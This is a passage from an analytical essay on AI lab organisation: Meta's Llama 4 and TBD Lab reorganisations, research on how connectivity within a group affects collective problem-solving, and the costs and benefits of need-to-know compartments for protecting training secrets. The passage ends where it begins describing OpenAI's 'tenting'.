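In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that FAIR would combine with GenAI, a product group that Meta had set up the year before. GenAI had developed Llama 2. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, compared the move to Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind. Zuckerberg also promised researchers hardware equivalent to 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

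The two groups did not stay together for long, if they ever fully combined. In May 2025 Meta split its AI staff into a product team and a unit called AGI Foundations, responsible for the Llama models. FAIR remained separate, except for one multimedia team, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, told staff in a memo that the aim was to give each group more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". Teams that depend less on each other can move faster, but have less reason to look at each other's work.

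Closer ties and more chips don't seem to have stopped the fighting. In *RSI's human factors*, Lambert (2026) describes Meta's old Llama organisation as "known for political infighting" and thinks the company was right to scrap it. He gives no examples and was not there, though he has talked to many people in the industry.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. In an interview that spring, Dwarkesh Patel told Zuckerberg that Maverick, one of the released versions, was 35th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. Zuckerberg answered that many such tests were easy to game. He said his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick that could rank at the top, but that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was still unhappy enough with Llama 4's direction to rebuild the team. By August, Meta had stopped working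 to release Behemoth, the largest version, because it had not performed as hoped.

### Whether Llama 4 was an organisational failure

Ross Taylor, who led the Galactica language model at Meta and later worked on reasoning for Llama, thinks the organisation failed rather than the researchers. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, recorded in the summer of 2025, he tells Nathan Lambert that politics, not a lack of talent, holds back most large language-model projects.

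Taylor reasons that machine learning advances mainly by experiment. Talent helps people design small tests and abandon dead ends quickly, but much of the rest is hard work, good infrastructure and resources. Labs that failed publicly already had very good people, and he doesn't think talent differs much between labs. He concludes that when one lab makes a worse model than another, the usual reason is that it is bad at getting resources to the people who could use them.

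Taylor's evidence is his own career, which he calls his "n=1 experience". He worked on Llama, which makes his experience valuable but also gives him a reason to defend his former colleagues. In the same interview, he says that every lab is deeply chaotic and changes direction every week. If so, chaos alone can't explain why Llama 4 failed when other labs' models succeeded. Taylor distinguishes between labs that function despite the chaos and labs that don't, but this doesn't explain much unless we can tell them apart by something other than the quality of their models.

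More detailed accounts of Llama 4 describe several kinds of failure. In *Meta Superintelligence*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blame specific technical choices in Behemoth. To save memory, Meta had the model process text in fixed blocks, and the start of each block had little access to what came before. This made long chains of reasoning difficult, and Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem. Meta also changed how the model assigned work to its specialised parts during the training run, and it switched from public web data to pages from its own crawler, which it struggled to clean.

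They also describe competing research directions, with no leader to decide between them. Some design choices went into the model without proper testing. This failure of integration would have been harmful even if the researchers had all got along.

The report doesn't explain why Meta changed the data partway through. Lambert suggested to Taylor that middle managers may have wanted their own data in the model to get promoted. That would be a clear case of the pursuit of credit distorting research, but Lambert was guessing from what he called rumours. He added that he didn't think Meta normally worked that way.

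Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gives an explanation for Meta's lag in AI that doesn't involve rivalry. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that a lab needs some people improving the current model and others exploring entirely new approaches. He said Meta put everything it had into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it started on Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text.

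Bosworth was one of the company's top executives at the time, and an honest mistake about research planning is a more comfortable explanation than infighting. But his explanation fits part of the technical record. Patel and colleagues list the fixed blocks of text, which hampered reasoning, and the way Behemoth's mixture of experts assigned work as two of the main causes. A team that started late on both might well have had several half-tested ideas and little time to choose between them. Bosworth's explanation doesn't cover the trouble with the training data, which Patel and colleagues consider central to many of Llama 4's problems.

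Most of these accounts support Taylor's view that the failure was organisational, but organisational failures can have many causes besides rivalry. Managers can neglect long-term research, or fail to choose between plans, even when no group wants another to fail. The only specific link between Llama 4 and rivalry is Lambert's guess about the data.

### TBD Lab

Zuckerberg responded by buying 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for about $14 billion and hiring its 28-year-old head, Alexandr Wang. In a June 2025 memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg made Wang chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included the existing research and product teams, FAIR and a new lab to build the next generation of models. The new lab became known as TBD Lab, for "to be determined".

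Although this formally put everyone under one boss, TBD Lab was kept separate. Meta put it in a siloed space next to Zuckerberg's office to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy, according to two people cited in Tan's 2025 New York Times article, *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*. By June 2026 it had about 100 researchers in a secure area that required special badges, and staff from other teams had occasionally tried to sneak in, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*. The badges and secrecy make it look like a compartment, but the only reason Tan's sources gave for the separation was to avoid bureaucracy.

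Inside the lab, Meta tried to reduce competition for management posts by having few layers of management. Zuckerberg called the lab's structure "very flat" and compared it to "a group science project" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). More than 200 researchers report directly to Wang, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with him.

Job titles still mattered at the top of Meta's AI group. Four people told the Financial Times that Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, threatened to leave within days of joining and signed paperwork to return to OpenAI, shortly before Meta named him chief AI scientist (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025, *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*). Meta replied that Zhao had been the scientific lead from the start and that it had waited until the team was in place to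 formalize his title.

A former insider also said that some recruits were frustrated by competition within Meta for the computing power they had been promised. Meta said it believed TBD Lab had more compute per researcher than any other lab in the industry. Both could be true, because recruits who come to run enormous experiments will compete for chips even when the average share is large.

The lab's most public disputes were with executives outside it. *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), Slashdot's summary of a New York Times article, reports that in meetings in the autumn of 2025, Wang told people privately that he disagreed with Cox and Bosworth. They wanted his team to use Instagram and Facebook data to train a model that would improve the company's feeds and advertising, but Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before thinking about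 products. The summary describes an "us-versus-them mentality" among the newcomers.

The dispute over money was closer to a rivalry than the disagreement about what to build, because any money one side gained, the other lost. Bosworth ran Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's glasses and virtual-reality products, and the Times reported that Meta had asked him to cut $2 billion from the division's proposed budget to fund Wang's team. Meta disputed this. *Reports*, Keegan and Molla's summary for Sherwood News, gives Meta's reply that the next year's budget wasn't final, which doesn't rule out the request. Cox had already lost some authority to the new lab. He had overseen generative AI until Wang began reporting directly to Zuckerberg, though Meta said Cox remained "heavily involved" in its AI work.

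Meta rejected some of these stories. When a source told Murphy and colleagues that Zuckerberg and Wang were struggling to agree on a timeline, the company called the claim "manufactured tension without basis in fact". It also said some departures were normal for an organisation of its size. Nearly everyone who described conflict was anonymous, and those who had lost influence had the most reason to talk. But Meta had just spent billions of dollars on Wang and his team, so it had a strong reason to deny any trouble.

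### The argument over credit for Muse Spark

In April 2026 TBD Lab released its first model, Muse Spark. Meta presented it as "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). People familiar with the project told the Financial Times that TBD Lab had tried to write an entirely new training codebase and had run into difficulties. It ended up using some of Meta's existing infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with Llama 4. When Wang said the model had been developed "from scratch", some staff were annoyed that the Llama team had received no acknowledgement.

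If this is right, TBD Lab's secrecy mostly kept information from getting out. The lab could use the older teams' work, but those teams couldn't see what the lab was doing. This arrangement avoids some duplicated effort inside the lab, but it is hard on the older teams. They supply code and data to a project they can't follow, then read in the announcement that it was built from scratch, which gives them less reason to help the next time the lab needs a dataset explained.

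Taylor had worried about something like this before Muse Spark existed. He expected the new group to make very good models and thought starting afresh was the right approach. But he thought it was a shame that companies were so bad at recognising the talent they already had, and worked people hard on one generation of models before moving on to a new group.

The resentment at Meta came after TBD Lab was separated from other staff, which suggests that separation can cause rivalry. But Meta gave the newcomers enormous pay packages at the same time, which could also explain the resentment. Fortune (2026) reported in July that repeated reorganizations had left staff feeling whiplashed, and that a new unit had moved engineers onto data-collection work that some found mind-numbing. These employees might have resented TBD Lab even if it had not been separated from them.

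### What competition and separation achieved

Despite the friction, the separate lab has produced a line of models that Meta now builds on. Muse Spark scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a difficult test of medical knowledge, ahead of every competitor in the comparison Fortune (2026) reported in April. Meta admitted that Muse Spark was weaker at coding and long tasks, and several employees told the Financial Times that staff who tried it for programming still preferred Anthropic's Claude. An improved version followed in July.

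Meta released its personal agent, also called Muse, in September, and it quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that in October Meta released Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that the company calls frontier-class. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, told the Financial Times that TBD Lab had done a "very impressive" amount of work in a short time. A former employee replied, in effect, that Wang and Zuckerberg had set a low bar for Muse Spark while other labs were moving fast. That criticism dates from June and is weaker since the release of Muse Wonder.

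Competition may have helped too. "Nothing motivates someone to work hard like personal competition", Lambert writes. He mentions the mutual dislike between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and thinks SemiAnalysis's verdict that Gemini was finished pushed the Gemini team to some of its best work. Gemini 4 Argon came out less than eight weeks after that verdict, so the verdict could have helped with at most the final weeks of its development.

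Lambert's examples are all of competition between companies, which gives people inside each company a reason to share. An engineer at Google who wants to beat OpenAI benefits when another group at Google finds something useful, but an engineer who mainly wants to beat that group is set back by it. A lab can therefore have much of the motivation that competition provides without internal rivalry, as long as people care more about the outside competitor. Taylor also thinks friendly competition is part of the culture at successful labs, but would hire people who want to help each other, because progress depends on how quickly a whole group can run experiments.

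Lambert doesn't think rebuilding an organisation always works. He thinks too many rounds of departures without a plan have held back xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Meta came close to that pattern when it reorganised in August 2025 for the fourth time in six months. Mimansa Jaiswal, a research scientist at Meta, joked on X, "One more reorg and everything will be fixed."

### Opposite remedies at Google and Meta

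Google responded to falling behind by merging two labs, while Meta created a new one and closed it off from the rest of the company. Google announced its first Gemini models less than eight months after its merger, and Meta released Muse Spark a little more than nine months after announcing its new lab. Both companies made similar recoveries after opposite changes in structure, so neither recovery is strong evidence for the structure that company chose.

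Other changes were more alike. Both companies were at a low point, when some improvement was likely anyway, and both chief executives had decided that catching up in AI was urgent. Meta also expected to raise its capital spending from $72.2 billion in 2025 to between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026, and had hired many new researchers. Because Meta bought more resources and more talent, what happened fits both Taylor's view that resources matter more than talent and the advice in Wang's first memo to Zuckerberg that "talent density" matters most.

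At Meta, moving groups closer together did not end their rivalry, at least when the groups never fully merged and still wanted different things. Separating a new team from the older ones did not prevent progress either, perhaps because the new team could still use the older teams' code and data.

Both companies also decided which group would build the main model. That ended the contest in the table above, in which two groups hold back improvements because the company will choose only one of their models, but groups were still rivals for scarce resources. After Google's merger, its AI lab competed with the cloud division for chips, and after Meta created TBD Lab, the argument was over Reality Labs' budget.

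## When separation helps

Richard Nelson's fighter aircraft example gives a company a reason to fund several teams, but not to keep them apart. The argument for keeping them apart is that people who see the same results tend to agree about what looks best, and most of them then work on it. If a better idea needs another year to produce good results, there may be nobody left to work on it. As Brackbill and Centola (2020) describe this theory, the faster a moderately good solution spreads through an organisation, the more likely people are to drop new, unproven ideas and settle for it.

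If the theory is right, the slow spread of ideas has a benefit as well as a drawback. The evidence for the theory comes mostly from computer simulations and experiments with volunteers.

### Teams on a rugged landscape

David Lazer and Allan Friedman published an influential simulation of this in 2007. Each simulated problem-solver holds one possible solution, a string of yes-or-no choices. The choices interact, so changing one can make another better or worse. Researchers call such a problem rugged because, if height stands for quality, the solutions form a landscape with many hills. Someone who only steps uphill will usually get stuck on a low one.

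Lazer and Friedman simulated groups of problem-solvers and varied who could see whose solutions. In each round, a problem-solver copied the best solution among its contacts if it beat its own. Otherwise it changed one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped. When everyone could see everyone else, the group improved quickly, but all its members soon had the same solution. Groups with few connections improved more slowly but ended with better solutions, because some members were still exploring alternatives when the early favourite stopped improving.

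In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (2006), Fang, Lee and Schilling simulated an organisation divided into teams. They published a later version in 2010 as *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*. In the 2006 version, each employee has beliefs about 100 questions, grouped in blocks of five. A block earns five points if all five beliefs are right and nothing otherwise. Each employee starts with random beliefs, each with a one-in-three chance of being right, so the chance of getting a whole block right is 1 in 243 and the average starting score is about 0.4 points out of 100.

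Employees then learn from contacts who score higher than they do. They can't tell which beliefs produced the higher scores, so on each question they adopt the majority belief among these contacts with a probability of 30%. Everyone has six contacts, at first nearly all in their own team of seven. Fang and colleagues then replaced some of these links with random links to other teams.

The organisation learned most when about 10% of the links crossed between teams. With more cross-links, it learned faster but ended with a lower score. The average score was only 36.7 when the researchers connected everyone to everyone, and close to zero when they removed all links between teams.

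The model therefore supports teams with some outside contacts, but counts strongly against sealed ones. It probably exaggerates the harm at both extremes, because nobody in it can make a discovery alone. Employees in the model can only recombine what their colleagues already believe, and an idea is lost once the last person drops it. But a researcher in a real AI lab can find the idea again in a paper or an experiment.

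### Four researchers and a new treatment

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a simpler choice, between an old method that everyone understands and a new one that may be better or worse. Nobody learns anything about the new method unless someone uses it. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he gives the example of four medical researchers who each use whichever treatment they think is better. The table shows each researcher's estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better.

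| Researcher | At the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

C and D try the new treatment. Suppose it is better, and each test has a 60% chance of pointing the right way. The chance that both tests point the wrong way is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. By Bayes' rule, each bad result a researcher sees multiplies their odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Two bad results reduce these to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, so D gives up. If D had seen only one bad result, the odds would have been 1.29, and D would have tested the treatment again.

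If all four see both results, they all return to the old treatment. Using the old treatment tells them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

The example can run for more than one round. When the new treatment is better, the chance that bad results ever outnumber good ones by n is (2/3)ⁿ. Researchers who share everything give up when bad results lead by two, which has a probability of 4/9, or 44%. If C and D work alone, D also gives up at a lead of two, but C gives up at a lead of one. The probability that both give up is 4/9 × 2/3, or 30%.

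Separation therefore makes the group less likely to lose the better treatment, but A and B benefit only if somebody eventually tells them about it. Separation also leads to more tests of the new treatment when it is worse. Researchers who share everything drop it after ten tests on average, while C and D working alone need fifteen between them.

Zollman simulated larger groups too, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Scientists in a ring, who each saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better method more often than scientists who all saw one another's results, but they took much longer. He then tried the possible networks of three to six scientists and found the same trade-off. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two.

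Zollman later used stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. For decades most researchers focused on stomach acid, although a bacterium turned out to be the main cause of ulcers. Zollman thought too many people had believed one convincing study. But a later search of the medical literature suggests that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published, which makes this a poor example of harm from widely shared results.

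### Experiments with people

Real people also copy each other too soon. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had volunteers guess numbers and see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. But in an earlier version of the work, Mason and colleagues (2005) found that on easy problems, where the scores led steadily towards a single best answer, groups found it fastest when everyone could see everyone else's guesses and scores.

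Derex and Boyd (2016) used a harder problem in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*. They put 144 students into groups of six and asked them to make a cure for an imaginary virus from six ingredients. The best cures required two separate intermediate discoveries (Pacific Standard, *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*). Students in some groups could see all their members' solutions, while those in other groups could see only some members' solutions.

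None of the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, compared with 58% of the partially connected ones, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). There were only 24 groups, so if half were partially connected, 58% would be seven out of twelve. That difference is still too large to be due to chance, but the puzzle was designed to need two lines of work, so it favoured groups that pursued both.

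In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied how often people could see each other's work. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities, and each member had 17 attempts. Some groups saw each other's latest routes in every round, some in every third round, and some never. In a second set of trials, the computer saved each person's best route, which they could reload with one click.

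| | Constant contact | Every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| The same, with saved routes | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

The difference between 48.3% and 44.1% is small enough that it could be due to chance. Occasional contact did produce a better average route than no contact, and one about as good as constant contact produced. Even the person in the lead improved most when they saw the others' routes after a period apart. Those routes were worse than the leader's, but each contained some correct stretches that the leader had missed.

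When people could save their routes, occasional contact no longer helped. They found better routes on average but tried fewer new ones, and the three kinds of group found the shortest route about equally often. AI labs also save their work, and they start most experiments from the current best recipe. If their researchers behave like these volunteers, separating teams that all start from the same recipe will add little variety.

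Jesse Shore, one of the researchers, called the route-finding task "very stylized" in Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*. Brackbill and Centola tested the theory on a task closer to AI research, in competitions where data scientists looked for better statistical models. They found that groups whose networks spread solutions less efficiently discovered better models.

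Contact can also have different effects on different parts of research. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer studied networks of 16 people working on a complex problem in *Facts and Figuring* (2015). People in tightly knit clusters collected a wider variety of information but came up with a narrower range of theories. A lab might therefore gain by sharing its raw results, including failures, even if it wants several independent opinions about what they mean.

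### How hard the problem has to be

The main objection to Zollman's argument is that his result depends on the numbers he chose. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran his simulations with many other values (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) and found that fewer connections helped only when there were few scientists, each collected little data at a time, and the two methods were almost equally good. Otherwise, fewer connections just slowed everyone down. The blogger jweisber has since reproduced some of their results.

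In Zollman's simulations, the old method works 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues simulated groups of ten scientists who each tried their preferred method 1,000 times per round. The ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The random error in one scientist's 1,000 trials is about 1.6 percentage points, so the ring helps when the true difference between the methods is a small fraction of that error and stops helping by the time the difference is about one and a half times as large as the error.

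Larger groups gain little from separation, even when the methods are nearly equal. With 100 scientists, the ring always found the better method and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

The example of the four medical researchers shows why better tests remove the effect. The table gives the chance that the better treatment is lost. For C and D alone, this means that both give up on it.

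| Chance that a test points the right way | All results shared | C and D work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 37% |
| 60% | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 18% | 18% |
| 80% | 6% | 6% |

When tests are right more than 66% of the time, a single bad result outweighs D's initial optimism, so D, working alone, gives up as soon as bad results outnumber good ones by one, just as C does. If they share, their results arrive in pairs and a good one cancels a bad one, so they give up only when bad results lead by two. The chance that both give up on the better treatment is the same whether or not they share.

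Rosenstock and colleagues leave open the possibility that the effect occurs in real science. They note that Mason and colleagues found that less connected groups did better on harder searches, which fits the idea that connections matter most when the problem is difficult. But they object that nobody knows which real research communities resemble Zollman's model closely enough for its result to apply.

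They also point out that there are better remedies than hiding data from people who already have too little of it. Researchers who are stubborn or like to explore will keep testing a method after a few bad results. A group can also agree on how much evidence it needs before dropping an idea. Zollman himself showed in 2010 that people with very firm initial beliefs keep trying a variety of methods even when they share everything. But if they are both stubborn and poorly informed, they may never agree.

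In a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, which Rosenstock and colleagues also examined, scientists sometimes tried the method they thought was worse. When they did so often enough, the fully connected group did better than the ring. Temporary variety seems to be what helps in all these models, and separation is only one way to get it.

### Whether frontier training is hard enough

AI research is clearly rugged, since changes interact and often fail to work together. It is less clear that its tests are noisy enough for separation to help. In *DataDecide*, small models picked the better of two text collections about 80% of the time, and at that rate separation does not help the four medical researchers. But 80% is an average over easy and difficult comparisons, and the test must be closer to chance when two collections are nearly equal.

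A mistake also matters least in those close comparisons. Zollman's scientists lose a tenth of a percentage point by choosing the wrong method. An AI lab that wrongly rejects a change worth 0.6% also loses little, unless it makes the same kind of mistake dozens of times.

The serious mistakes are more likely to involve rejecting ideas that look useless in small models but turn out to be valuable in large ones. Separating teams does little to prevent these mistakes, because teams that all rely on small tests will be misled in the same way. To avoid them, someone has to believe in the idea enough to fund a larger test.

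Mistakes tend to last longer when ideas take more time and compute to test. If a test takes an hour, somebody will probably try an abandoned idea again. But a lab may have enough compute for only one or two attempts at a large run, so an approach that fails for some accidental reason may not get another chance. A frontier lab has hundreds of researchers, but far fewer groups with enough chips for a large experiment. On questions that require one, the lab may resemble one of Zollman's small groups more than a community of 100.

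Separation is less useful when everyone's work has to end up in a single model. In the route-finding experiment, a group succeeded if any one member found the shortest route. A lab, however, has to merge many people's improvements, and the longer its teams work apart, the more likely they are to build on conflicting choices. Sealed teams also do worst in Fang and colleagues' simulation, where success requires combining beliefs from different people. If separation helps in frontier training, it should help most early, while teams are still choosing an approach, and least once an integrator is assembling the training recipe.

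OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size, which misled several labs for two years, is a good example of what advocates of separation fear. But the DeepMind researchers who corrected it knew the advice and had made the same mistake themselves. They found the error by running many more experiments, which supports Rosenstock and colleagues' preference for more testing over less communication.

### AlphaFold and distance from products

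AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous result, appears to support separation. DeepMind began working on protein folding in 2016, when it had no obvious use in Google's search engine or advertising. The first version of AlphaFold won an international prediction contest in 2018, and a redesigned version came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements in 2020. The project might not have lasted those four years if its team had also had to help with each year's product releases.

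The AlphaFold team worked at a distance from Google's products but used Google's research freely. The 2020 version borrowed ideas from Google's transformer, and its programmers used JAX and trained it on Google's chips. Since the transformer was public, AlphaFold is not evidence that the two labs shared enough, but it does show that a long project can use other groups' results without being absorbed into their work.

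Fang and colleagues also describe this kind of protection, citing earlier management research that supports isolating new product teams, at least temporarily, because they otherwise face pressure to conform to the company's existing practices. Their simulation doesn't test this. It models who learns from whom and leaves out customers, deadlines and the managers whose orders such a team would want to avoid.

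Later events at Google and Meta suggest that the worry is reasonable. Google moved John Jumper and Jonas Adler, two of AlphaFold's creators, to its effort to catch up in programming, and Meta, by Andrew Bosworth's account, put everyone on Llama 3. In both companies, managers took researchers off long-term work to work on the next model, and limiting what those researchers could read would not have prevented this.

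A lab can also prevent this without corporate distance. Google Brain was closer to Google's products than DeepMind was, yet it let a team work on machine learning for smell. The merged lab continued to work on weather prediction and automated theorem-proving. Long-term research mainly needs a manager with a budget who is willing to leave people alone for years. DeepMind had such a manager in Demis Hassabis, who had wanted to use AI for science since before Google bought the company.

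People remember AlphaFold because it worked. DeepMind's distance from Google's products also protected projects that failed, and DeepMind still underestimated the value of larger language models around 2019. Judging whether that distance helped research overall would require comparing all the long projects it protected with those Brain started at the same time, including the ones each lab abandoned.

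## The argument for need-to-know, and what it costs

Unlike the distance that protected AlphaFold, compartments are meant to keep a lab's results from competitors and foreign governments. A company could acknowledge all the harm compartments do to its research and still want them if leaks would do more harm.

### Amodei's argument

In 2023 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that Anthropic limits knowledge of each compute multiplier to the people who need it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

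1. Some training secrets are short enough for one person to carry out in their head. Amodei compared them to "a one line equation", though he said others are more complicated.
2. If everyone in a company of 1,000 people knows every secret, the company will have a leaker and a spy. Amodei said he could guarantee both.
3. People can't give away a secret they have never heard.
4. A company should therefore tell people about a compute multiplier only if their work requires it.

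Anthropic, which then had about 150 employees, had introduced these limits over the previous few months. Amodei called them the standard strategy of intelligence agencies and resistance cells. A handful of people could still leak everything, and a larger number could each leak one secret. He encouraged every other AI company to do the same.

The first premise holds up well. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. They point out that the transformer, one of the most valuable ideas in the field, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which relates model size to the amount of training text, is even shorter.

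Short secrets are also the easiest for colleagues to use, since a one-line equation is as easy to share with another team as with a spy. Need-to-know therefore improves security most when it restricts the ideas that would otherwise spread through a lab with almost no effort.

The argument also assumes that a company loses less by hiding a multiplier from its own staff than by risking a leak, which Amodei did not defend in that exchange. He could have replied that the people on the list will put the multiplier into the main training run, so the company's best model benefits even if most employees never hear of it. That is a good reply for a finished improvement, but it is weaker when somebody off the list would have found a better version or noticed that the improvement conflicts with their own work.

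Amodei was still worried about short secrets in 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and wanted more help from the US government. He didn't say whether Anthropic's own multipliers had leaked, and he gave no figure, then or in 2023, for how much the compartments hindered Anthropic's researchers.

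### How many people can keep a secret

To quantify Amodei's second premise, suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 99% for 1,000 people and 14% for 30.

Nobody has published a leak rate for AI labs, so the table also shows results for rates ten times lower and four times higher.

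| People who know the secret | 0.05% a year each | 0.5% a year each | 2% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5% | 14% | 45% |
| 150 | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

At the lowest rate, a company of 1,000 people would more likely than not go a year without a leak, so Amodei's guarantee depends on the rate being fairly high. At the highest rate, even a list of 30 people gives poor protection. The risk also grows over time. Thirty people keeping a secret for five years run the same risk as 150 keeping it for one, so short lists work best for secrets that will soon be out of date.

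Assuming the same fixed rate for everyone ignores how a need-to-know list could change that rate. Choosing careful people for the list would lower it, but a foreign intelligence service could also use the list to decide whom to approach. If being on the list made each person ten times as likely to leak, the chance of a leak from a list of 30 would rise from 14% to 79%, about the same as for 300 people at the original rate.

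People's chances of leaking aren't independent either. A competitor may hire several members of a team together, and a spy may recruit a friend. Such clusters make leaks less frequent than the formula predicts for the same average rate, but each leak reveals more. A hacker can also break into a shared repository without anyone leaking, and shortening the list of people doesn't prevent this unless the company also locks the files.

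Ordinary resignations may matter more than spies. If a list has 30 people and each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all of them stay that year is about 4%. Many of those who leave will join competitors, and they will still remember the one-line equation. They may be honest enough not to repeat it, but they can hardly forget that it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts considered former employees a risk that even the least capable adversary could exploit.

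### What compartments would have to cost to be a mistake

Compartments limit what each leak reveals more than they prevent leaks. Amodei estimated in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls about fourfold a year. Eight multipliers of 1.2 multiply to 4.3, so a lab that made all this progress by itself would find about eight a year. Suppose the lab has 1,000 employees, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year. It can tell everyone about every multiplier, or limit knowledge of each one to a list of 30 people.

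| Expected number of the eight multipliers that leak in a year | Everyone knows all eight | 30 people know each one |
|---|---|---|
| Each leaker reveals everything they know | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Each leaker reveals only one multiplier | 3.7 | 1.1 |

In the second row, the open company keeps 4.3 of its eight multipliers to itself. The compartmented company keeps 6.9 if it also finds eight. If the compartments slowed its research so much that it found only five, it would keep 4.3, the same as the open company.

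The open company would be better off, however, with a combined multiplier of 4.3 for its own models, compared with 2.5 for the compartmented one. A company that cares only about staying ahead of one competitor might accept the lower figure, but a company that wants the best possible model should not. Compartments do much better in the first row, because the open company then keeps almost nothing to itself.

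This example assumes that a competitor can use whatever it hears, but RAND's report points out that a stolen training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The example also assumes that everyone who could use a multiplier is on the list for it. If eight sealed groups each made one of the eight discoveries and never combined them, each group would have a multiplier of only 1.2, and no plausible reduction in leaks would make up for that. Some people have to be on every list to combine the discoveries, which is presumably why Amodei allowed for a very small number of people who could leak everything.

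Compartments are therefore worthwhile if they slow research a little, but not if they prevent about three in eight discoveries. There is little evidence about where real labs fall in that range.

### What secrecy costs a firm

In *Keeping Organizational Secrets* (1997), the management scholar Julia Liebeskind examines the costs of the ways firms protect their knowledge, such as rules for employees, pay that encourages them to stay, and the isolation of one group from another. A firm bears these costs whether or not anyone tries to steal its secrets.

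Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how the burden of need-to-know might grow at an AI lab. They set out five levels of security for ideas, each meant to stop a more capable thief than the last. At the second level, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and the burden is small. The third adds formal lists, codewords and a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment, and people begin to notice the constraints. The top two levels would change how the whole organisation works.

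In one of the report's examples, a data researcher wants to know how much a training recipe's efficiency depends on the text it is trained on. With no compartments, she asks on the company's chat system and a colleague pastes in the entire recipe. At the highest level, she can't ask anyone directly because she doesn't know who works on it. People at that level also can't belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. The report calls this particularly challenging in AI because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which is roughly an integrator's job.

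The report drew on 20 experts, who generally agreed that security was needed and that strict security would have significant drawbacks, but disagreed about whether it was worth them. None of them measured the drawbacks. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research. Most of the others worked in security or intelligence, so they are well placed to judge how a spy might get in but less able to judge how many good ideas a data researcher misses when she can't ask a question. Daniel Gross's study of wartime patents did measure a drawback of secrecy, but for inventors who could not see a hidden invention rather than for people working inside a compartment.

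### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI provides the best public view of how a frontier lab compartmentalizes its work. It calls the practice "tenting" and used it in 2024 while developing o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Financial Times described the system in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company.

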